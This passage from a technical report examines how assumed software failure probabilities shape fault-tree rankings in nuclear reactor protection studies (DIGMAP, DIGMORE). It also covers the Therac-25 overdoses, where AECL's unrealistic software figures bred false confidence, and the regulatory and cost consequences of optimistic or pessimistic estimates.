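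NRG's low software share, and much of ÚJV's, resulted from how hardware failures were modelled. The protection system has 16 identical cards that receive sensor signals, and at least six of them have to fail before the whole system is lost. The program that both organisations used could not list every combination of 16 cards, so it treated any failure of four or more as a failure of all 16. This raised the cards' contribution to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, some 20 times VTT's value. As a result, NRG's software share was less than half of VTT's, although their software figures were almost the same.

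Hardware testing has a similar effect on the software share. Technicians test the hardware fully every six months, and automatic checks find many of the failures in between. In one variation of VTT's model, a daily check finds every hardware failure. The probability that the scram signal fails then drops to 1.65 × 10⁻⁴, and software accounts for 97% of it. With equally reliable software but none of the automatic checks, the probability is 6.43 × 10⁻⁴ and software accounts for 25%.

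Raising the beta factor is not always the cautious choice. EDF split the application software into pieces for each signal and safety function, then varied the beta factor between the pieces.

| Beta factor | Scram signal fails | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.84 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 3.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.08 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 2.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.31 × 10⁻⁵ |

The scram signal has two independent routes, so shared failures make it less reliable. But the reactor needs several safety functions that have no substitute, and losing any one of them leads to core damage. If their software fails separately, there are several chances of an accident, rather than the single chance there would be if it all failed together. An analyst who enters a beta factor of 1 to be safe, which assumes that all failures are shared, may therefore underestimate the risk of core damage.

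### When software overtakes the pumps

The participants also varied each software failure probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹. Porthin and colleagues report that software dominates the results of most models once this probability reaches 10⁻³.

A short formula explains this threshold and reproduces VTT's core damage frequency to within 1%:

core damage per year ≈ 0.05 × (m + h + s)

Here 0.05 is the yearly frequency of losing the main water supply. The other terms are the probabilities that mechanical parts (m), the protection system's hardware (h) or its software (s) then cause core damage. In VTT's model, m is about 0.00102, h is 0.000077 and s is 0.00016. The software term is

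s = v + 6p

where v is the figure for application software in the voting units and p is the figure for platform software, which counts six times because it runs on six kinds of module. The application software that compares readings with limits is missing from the formula because VTT assumed that its versions in subsystems A and B fail independently.

The next table uses the formula to vary one figure at a time, with the other at its agreed value.

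| Value entered | Software share of core damage, varying application software | Software share of core damage, varying platform software |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 13% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13% | 39% |
| 10⁻³ | 49% | 85% |
| 10⁻² | 90% | 98% |

Lowering the software figures below the agreed values hardly changes the core damage frequency. Entering 10⁻⁶ for application software instead of 10⁻⁴ lowers it by only 8%, but entering 10⁻² raises it about ninefold. So the owner again needs evidence that rules out the high values.

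The 10⁻³ threshold is a crossover value like the one in Ashmore's tree. Losing either the protection system or certain pumps is enough to cause core damage, so both losses sit under the same OR gate. Software overtakes the mechanical parts when s exceeds m. This happens at about 10⁻³ for application software but at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for platform software, because the platform figure counts six times.

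The crossover therefore depends on m, and the participants had adjusted the mechanical figures. According to Porthin and colleagues, the participants reconsidered these figures after seeing early results, to keep "a balanced proportion between mechanical failures and I&C failures". They had good reason to, because the simplified reactor had a protection system with four divisions but only one set of pumps, whereas a real plant has duplicate pumps. With realistic figures for single pumps, mechanical failures would have hidden everything else.

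*Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture* (Tyrväinen and Björkman, 2024) gives the size of the adjustment in a later model of the same reactor, where every mechanical failure rate and probability was multiplied by 0.01. That model uses the same pump figures as the DIGMAP data in the Nuclear Energy Agency's appendices. A pump fails during a 24-hour run with probability 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, and two such pumps account for about 95% of m.

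Without the adjustment, m would be about 0.1. Software would then cause less than 0.2% of core damage at its agreed figures, and it would have to fail about once in ten demands to cause more core damage than the pumps. With an adjustment of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the crossover would be about 10⁻². The 10⁻³ threshold is therefore specific to this reference case, and the owner of a real plant has to calculate that plant's threshold from its own pumps and valves.

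The adjustment also determines which improvement looks best. In VTT's model, making one of the two critical pumps ten times more reliable cuts core damage by 34%, while doing the same for all the software that A and B share cuts it by 11%. The participants had set the balance between pumps and software, so these results don't show that pumps deserve three times as much attention. DIGMAP is much better evidence of how modelling choices change results from the same starting figures than of what to improve first.

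### Two subsystems with nothing in common

In the main comparison, subsystems A and B used identical modules, so most shared failures could disable both. The participants then tried a fully diverse version, in which A and B had no hardware, software or failures in common.

| Result | Range with identical modules | Range with full diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Scram signal fails | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
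| Core damage per year | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The scram signal becomes roughly a thousand times more reliable, because A and B now have to fail separately. Core damage falls by only 19% to 35%, depending on the model, because the pumps cause the rest. The signal to relieve pressure in the reactor becomes hardly any more reliable in most of the models, because only subsystem A can send it, so a different program in B doesn't help.

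Diversity reduces core damage frequency by 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year in NRG's model and by 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in VTT's, so an owner weighing cost against benefit could justify spending more than twice as much on it with NRG's model. Most of the difference between the two reductions comes from how NRG treats the 16 input cards.

### Do different programs fail independently?

The thousandfold improvement assumes that different programs never fail for the same reason. The 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson is the best-known test of that assumption. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs. The average version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.

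There is more than one way to apply this result to the reactor. With the agreed figures, the software in one subsystem fails about 2.6 times in 10,000 demands, counting both kinds of application software and all the platform software. If the failures were independent, both subsystems' software would fail together with probability

0.00026 × 0.00026 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸

If this figure were ten times as high, at 7 × 10⁻⁷, VTT's probability of losing the scram signal would rise from 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 9 × 10⁻⁷.

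The other way is to assume that a fixed fraction of one program's failures also affects the other. Hatton's calculation that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times more reliable than a single version is consistent with a fraction anywhere from about 4% to 20%. At 5%, both subsystems' software would fail together with probability

0.00026 × 0.05 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 50 times the scram-signal figure VTT calculated for full diversity. The improvement from identical to different subsystems would then be about eighteenfold instead of nearly a thousandfold.

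The two methods give such different results because the reactor's software is assumed to be more reliable than the programs in the experiment. If failures are independent, the chance of two programs failing together falls with the square of the failure probability, but if a fixed fraction of failures is shared, it falls only in proportion. The experiment doesn't show which method is right for more reliable software. The 5% method is safer, because a shared misunderstanding could well survive the work that removes other mistakes.

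The experiment also gave its 27 versions identical inputs, while A and B detect the need for a scram from different measurements, which should make coincident failures rarer in the reactor. But all 27 versions had the same specification, and Knight and Leveson counted only departures from the correct answer, so their results don't measure how often two teams would work from the same wrong idea of how a reactor behaves, which would make coincident failures more common.

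The dispute makes little difference to the core damage figure here. At 5%, shared failures would raise VTT's figure for full diversity from 5.08 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5.15 × 10⁻⁵ a year. At 20%, it would be about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, still well below the 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for identical subsystems. An owner could therefore justify diverse subsystems without assuming that they are independent. But an owner who had to meet a limit of one in a million for scram failure could not rely on the calculated 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

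### A reactor with more backups

A follow-on project, DIGMORE, began in 2022 and added the systems that DIGMAP had left out. The reactor now has a second protection system of a different design, a hard-wired manual backup, and an ordinary control system that runs the main water supply. Priority units determine which command reaches each pump or valve. The original protection system and its software figures are unchanged. The second protection system's figures are ten times higher, at 10⁻³ for application software and 10⁻⁴ for platform software.

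Tyrväinen and Björkman calculated a core damage frequency of 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ a year for VTT's preliminary model, of which instrumentation and control contributed 9.3%. The next table gives each system's Fussell-Vesely importance. These shares overlap where an accident requires several systems to fail.

| System | Share of core damage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 7.3% |
| Second protection system | 1.9% |
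| Priority units | 0.17% |
| Original protection system | 0.025% |
| Manual backup | 0.025% |

In VTT's DIGMAP model, the original protection system contributed about 20% of core damage. It now contributes 0.025%, although nobody has improved its software, because a manual backup and a second protection system together catch nearly all of its failures. They do so even though the manual backup fails about once in 12 demands and the second protection system is less reliable than the first.

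Risk achievement worth changes just as much. In DIGMAP, core damage would become about 800 times more likely if the protection system were certain to fail. In DIGMORE, a rough calculation from the system's share suggests it would only about double. This assumes that the two protection systems fail independently. If 5% of the failures in the original system's shared software also defeated the second system, the original system's contribution would nearly quadruple, but only to about 0.1% of core damage.

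The ordinary control system ranks first, although it is not a safety system, because it can start the accident by wrongly stopping the main water supply. Tyrväinen and Björkman use one rate for these false commands, 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for a processor, and assume that it covers both hardware and software, so an analyst can't tell from the ranking how much of the 7.3% is due to software. An owner who looked only at whether safety software responds when needed would miss the largest digital contributor.

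The ranking also depends on which accident is the top event. If the reactor fails to shut down, both protection systems and the manual backup must have failed, so each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%. But the model puts the frequency of this accident at only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, so it barely affects a ranking based on all core damage.

VTT has since varied the design and the software failure probabilities. In its December 2025 results, removing the backup systems increased the risk significantly, and the priority units became much less reliable when they were all of one type. The importance of software was still quite sensitive to the failure probabilities the analysts assumed.

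## Has a wrong figure sent effort to the wrong place?

DIGMAP shows that modelling choices can change a calculated ranking, but nobody spent money on a real plant because of that ranking. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits, regulators' files and company letters to reconstruct a real case involving a radiotherapy machine. It describes what the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), calculated, what it then repaired and what kept failing. AECL installed eleven of these machines, and six patients received massive overdoses in known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987.

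The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, which it made by firing an electron beam at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the equipment between the beam and the patient absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the turntable and the beam settings didn't match, the patient could receive the full beam. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

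### The 1983 fault tree

AECL drew up a fault tree for the Therac-25 in March 1983. Its analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. The only computer errors they counted came from faulty hardware and from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. Yet they assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL did not justify either number in its report.

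This was worse than openly leaving the software out. A reviewer who looked for the computer in the tree would have found it with a tiny figure beside it, and could easily have missed that the figure covered only hardware. The wrong-energy leaf was under an OR gate, so that failure alone was enough to produce the wrong energy.

The software had also been tested less than the assumption suggests. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that it had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the software had run all those hours without failure, the lowest failure rate one could claim with 99% confidence under the failure-free test rule would be about one failure in 590 hours.

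Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the book *Safeware*, that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. If the first overdose came after 50,000 treatments, the rate was roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment. That is 5,000 times AECL's figure for the wrong mode and two million times its figure for the wrong energy. The comparison is rough because one event gives only a loose estimate of a rate, and because Leveson and Turner give no unit for the 1983 figures. But the gap would still be large if the estimate were off by a factor of ten in either direction.

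### The repair after the Hamilton overdose

On 26 July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, came for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds and its display showed no dose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did. This happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a typical single dose is about 200.

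AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the three switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and found that a single wrong signal could make the position ambiguous. Its engineers changed the position code to tolerate one failed switch, and the software to check that the turntable was moving properly. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". In its final incident report, it admitted that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

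Leveson and Turner guess that the claim came from multiplying the switch's failure probability, typically 10⁻⁵, by that of another safeguard. If one switch failure was dangerous before the repair and two independent switch failures were needed afterwards, the probability fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, which is exactly the improvement AECL claimed. But this improvement applies to only one cut set. Any software fault that could misplace the turntable by itself adds the same amount to the total probability before and after the repair.

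| Software figure added to the switch failures | Total before repair | Total after repair | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100,000-fold |
| 4 × 10⁻⁹ (AECL's 1983 figure for the wrong mode) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,400-fold |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ (rough rate from use) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5-fold |

The table treats all the figures as probabilities per treatment, which is a simplification. On that basis, the claim holds only if the software practically never fails. Even AECL's very low 1983 figure would have cut the improvement to about a fortieth of what the company told its customers.

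The repair removed a real weakness in the switches, but probably not the cause of the accident. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident that AECL traced to software.

Meanwhile, in September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a different repair, a potentiometer to verify the turntable's position without relying on the computer. The Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau asked for such an interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986, citing four more incidents with the turntable. AECL did not install one at that time. The bureau had also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction, so that the operator couldn't press a key to continue. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three.

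### How the claim misled a hospital

The clearest evidence that a calculated figure misdirected effort comes from a hospital in Yakima, Washington. AECL modified its machine in early September 1985. In December, a patient at the hospital developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment. The staff considered the slotted trays used to block part of the beam as a possible cause, and then chemotherapy. When they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes.

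The hospital's physicist later explained why nobody had pursued a fault in the machine. In its letter, AECL had promised the improvement of five orders of magnitude, which the physicist converted to 10,000,000 percent. With such an improvement, the physicist wrote, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". Leveson and Turner quote this from a report the physicist wrote after a second overdose at the hospital, so hindsight may have shaped the explanation. The staff also had no means of investigating the machine further, and AECL had told them that it knew of no similar injuries, which gave them other reasons not to pursue a fault.

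AECL answered the hospital's enquiry on 24 February 1986 with a letter giving two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage. According to Leveson's appendix, AECL believed this partly because of the calculated improvement. Less than four weeks later, the first of two patients in Tyler, Texas, received a fatal overdose.

### The faults that remained

The Tyler accidents began when the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, and went back to correct it. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If an experienced operator made the correction quickly enough, one part of the program acted on it but another did not. The turntable then moved into position for one treatment while the beam kept its settings for the other.

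After the first overdose, on 21 March 1986, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the fault. They suggested an electrical problem, so an independent engineering firm checked whether the machine could give a patient a shock. The firm found nothing wrong, and the machine went back into service on 7 April. Four days later a second patient received an overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the fault at will, and found that it depended on typing speed.

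A different fault caused the second Yakima overdose in January 1987. The program used a one-byte counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. On every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam came on while the turntable was still in the position used for lining up the patient. The kind of fault Daniels and Tudor describe, a counter that wraps round to zero, has therefore caused a real accident.

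The interlock that AECL had declined to fit would probably have prevented this overdose, because the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have prevented the overdoses at Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for the corrected prescription but the beam settings were wrong. A device that checked only the turntable's position would not have detected the error. Stopping the beam at Tyler required an independent check on the radiation itself or on the scanning magnets that spread the beam.

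The Therac-20 had such a check. Its software contained the same error that caused the Tyler overdoses. A physicist at the University of Chicago discovered this because fuses and breakers kept tripping, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students used the machine. The students made unusual mistakes at the keyboard, and the protective circuits shut the machine down before anyone was hurt.

This is about as close as accident history comes to an experiment on the value of a backup. A fault tree with a software failure figure near zero would have made those circuits look almost worthless, like component B in Ashmore's tree. The fuses also show how much a software failure figure depends on use, since the failures could stop for months when only experienced operators were at the keyboard.

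### The second analysis and its generic rate

After the second Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and asked AECL to advise hospitals against routine use. One FDA director wrote in an internal memo that even if the latest software correction worked, he was "not convinced" that the software had no other dangerous faults. The agency therefore wanted hardware protection as well. Leveson and Turner report that by July 1987 AECL's plan included the potentiometer and an independent circuit to stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

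AECL also prepared a new safety analysis, which this time included software. The final version appeared in November 1988. The analysts gave every software event a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which AECL justified by the machine's operating history. Leveson and Turner describe the analysis in a sidebar, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, and object to using one rate for every type of software error. They compare it to using one rate for every possible failure of a car.

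As an average, the rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour is roughly consistent with the accident record, unlike the 1983 figures. At that rate, six overdoses would take about 60,000 hours of operation. Assuming each of the eleven machines ran for 2,000 hours a year, together they would reach that total in a little under three years.

AECL acknowledged that many of its fault trees included computer malfunction as a cause, so the results depended on the rate chosen. The analysts still valued the trees for identifying which single failures or combinations of failures could lead to a hazard, and Leveson and Turner agree. That benefit comes from the tree's structure, so it doesn't depend on the rate.

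However, the generic rate could not help AECL choose among software functions, so an outside consultant inspected the code for electron-beam scanning, energy selection, beam shutoff and dose calibration. The consultant found no path through the code that would cause an error, but could not be very confident about scanning and energy selection because their code was too complex for the time available. AECL decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for those two functions, but not for beam shutoff or dose calibration. The analysis called for ten hardware changes in all.

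One of the two functions that now needed an interlock was energy selection, which had been assigned a figure of 10⁻¹¹ in 1983. Assigning 10⁻⁴ removed the false reassurance, but deciding where to put the interlocks required reading the code and considering the likely harm from a malfunction. Leveson and Turner doubt, however, that anyone could rule out dangerous paths in a program of this design, even in the parts that the consultant called straightforward.

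### How much the figures were to blame

AECL completed the commercial machine in late 1982 and the fault tree in March 1983, so a bad fault tree can't have led the company to leave out the interlocks. The tree could, however, have prompted AECL to reconsider the existing design.

AECL's disbelief in overdoses also came before the claim about the switches. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked the company whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. By his account, its engineers called back three days later and said it could not. AECL calculated its improvement of five orders of magnitude only after the Hamilton accident in July.

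There is also no sign that a ranking of the fault tree's leaves led AECL to the switches. The engineers chose that repair because they thought a switch had failed. The calculation then exaggerated the repair's benefit, which was possible because it left out software. The engineers investigated poorly when they settled on an unproven cause, and a better software figure might not have prevented that.

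Leveson and Turner list unrealistic risk assessments as one of four contributing factors. The others are weak management and follow-up of reported incidents, overconfidence in software and the removal of hardware interlocks, and poor software engineering. In her appendix, Leveson gives the numbers more weight, arguing that the risk assessments "generated undue confidence in the machine". The physicist's own explanation supports this for the Yakima hospital. AECL, however, was already confident before the risk assessment. The analysts entered that confidence in the tree as an assumption, and two years later the hospital was given a similar assumption as the result of an analysis.

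A realistic figure in 1983 might not have saved anyone. With a software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the calculated benefit of independent interlocks would have been large, and an engineer who wanted them would have had a strong argument. But that argument might not have persuaded AECL, which declined to fit an independent interlock in 1985 and 1986 when a regulator, a consultant and a customer's lawyer all asked for one.

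The case is also unusual because, according to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in requirements, not in code. Trusting software in place of hardware is still a danger. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that the hardware backups still in use are often controlled by software. Such backups may not fail independently of the software.

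### A distorted ranking and the ALARP duty

Ashmore connects the ranking to the ALARP duty. Engineers consult the fault tree when they look for further safety measures. If they focus on the wrong components because the software figure is unrealistically low, they may miss a better measure elsewhere, and the owner's claim that nothing more was reasonably practicable could be false.

A wrong figure doesn't always lead to a breach of the duty, because the duty concerns the measures taken and not the accuracy of the fault tree. The spending limit for a better relief valve on the tank was £600,000 with one software figure and £6,000 with another. With either figure, the law would require a valve costing £2,000 but not one costing £1 million. The choice of figure changes what the law requires only if the valve's price falls between the two limits. A wrong figure always weakens the written argument,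 but it leads the owner to breach the duty only if a measure in that price range goes undone.

Ashmore also concludes that, since engineers can't measure the reliability of every program, a standard is unlikely to require them to measure it for any. An owner who only follows the standard may therefore miss an improvement that measurement would have revealed. This conclusion conflicts with HSE's approach of judging most cases by recognised good practice, and it is a fair criticism where the program is small enough to test.

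Ashmore thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone would choose which components to improve solely by calculation. The Therac-25 case supports this view, because AECL based its decisions about interlocks much more on accident reports, pressure from users and regulators, and an inspection of the code than on a ranking. But a number can do harm without being the sole basis for a decision. At Yakima, it was one of several reasons the search for a fault in the machine ended.

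### Costs of pessimism

The nearest documented case to a pessimistic figure wasting effort in the same way is the British assessment of the EPR, a reactor designed by EDF and AREVA. Its main protection system used Teleperm XS, with a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand. NEI Magazine reported that HSE challenged the basis for that figure. The companies had in effect claimed that this system and a second computer-based one would fail together only once in a billion demands, which assumes that they fail independently.

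EDF and AREVA responded by lowering their reliability claims and proposing a backup that did not use computers, according to the HSE Nuclear Directorate. Its successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, confirmed both changes in the next stage of the assessment. The designers also let data flow only one way, from the protection system to less important systems, and added displays and manual controls of the highest safety class.

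This is good evidence that a dispute over a software figure can change what gets built, but it is not evidence of waste. Suppose the reactor has one demand a year and a failure to shut down would cause £10 billion of harm (both figures are invented). If the two computer systems fail together once in a billion demands, even a perfect backup prevents only £10 of expected harm a year. If they fail together once in a million demands, it prevents £10,000 a year. Over sixty years, with a disproportion factor of ten, the spending limit is £6,000 in the first case and £6 million in the second. No practical amount of testing could confirm the lower probability, so nobody can show that the backup was unnecessary. The regulator's doubt was reasonable on the evidence it had.

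Thomas and Scarola (2018) report in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that some operators of American plants put off replacing ageing analogue controls because they found concerns about digital common cause failure too hard to resolve. They kept the old equipment going with costly engineering and maintenance, while suppliers and spare parts became scarcer. If the concerns were exaggerated, this effort went to the wrong place, and it may have reduced safety as well as wasted money.

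A pessimistic number was probably not the cause, though. Benner and Arndt write in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* that NRC's staff recommended treating digital common cause failure as "possible but unlikely", which is a verbal category rather than a probability. Zhang and colleagues describe the analyses of backups and diversity as mainly deterministic, meaning that engineers asked whether the plant would survive a failure, not how likely the failure was. They argue that such qualitative methods may greatly underestimate the safety gained from digital equipment. They were developing a quantitative alternative, so they had an interest in faulting existing practice, but their criticism suggests that operators suffered from having no accepted figure.

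Plants also had other reasons to wait. Power Magazine mentions that upgrades were very expensive and had not improved the plants' finances, and that operators worried about cybersecurity. Utilities had usually replaced old systems with direct equivalents, which left many of the advantages of digital equipment unused. Any estimate of the harm done by pessimism about software would have to separate its effects from those of these other causes.

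### No measure of misallocated effort

No published study appears to measure how often a wrong software figure has misdirected spending, or by how much. The evidence consists of arithmetic, which proves that a wrong figure can reverse a ranking, and cases in which people acted on bad numbers or argued over uncertain ones.

A proper study would need the ranking engineers had before they spent the money, a record of what they spent on each component, and a later, better estimate of how often the software failed. The third is the hardest to obtain, as Liu and colleagues found with the records of American nuclear plants.

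Engineers could run a smaller study now. They could take existing safety cases that contain an assumed software figure, test the programs that are small enough, and recalculate the ranking with the measured limits. They could then ask the owners whether the new ranking would have changed any decision. Ashmore's group was well placed to try this because it had tested a control algorithm already in service, but his paper does not report using the result in a fault tree.
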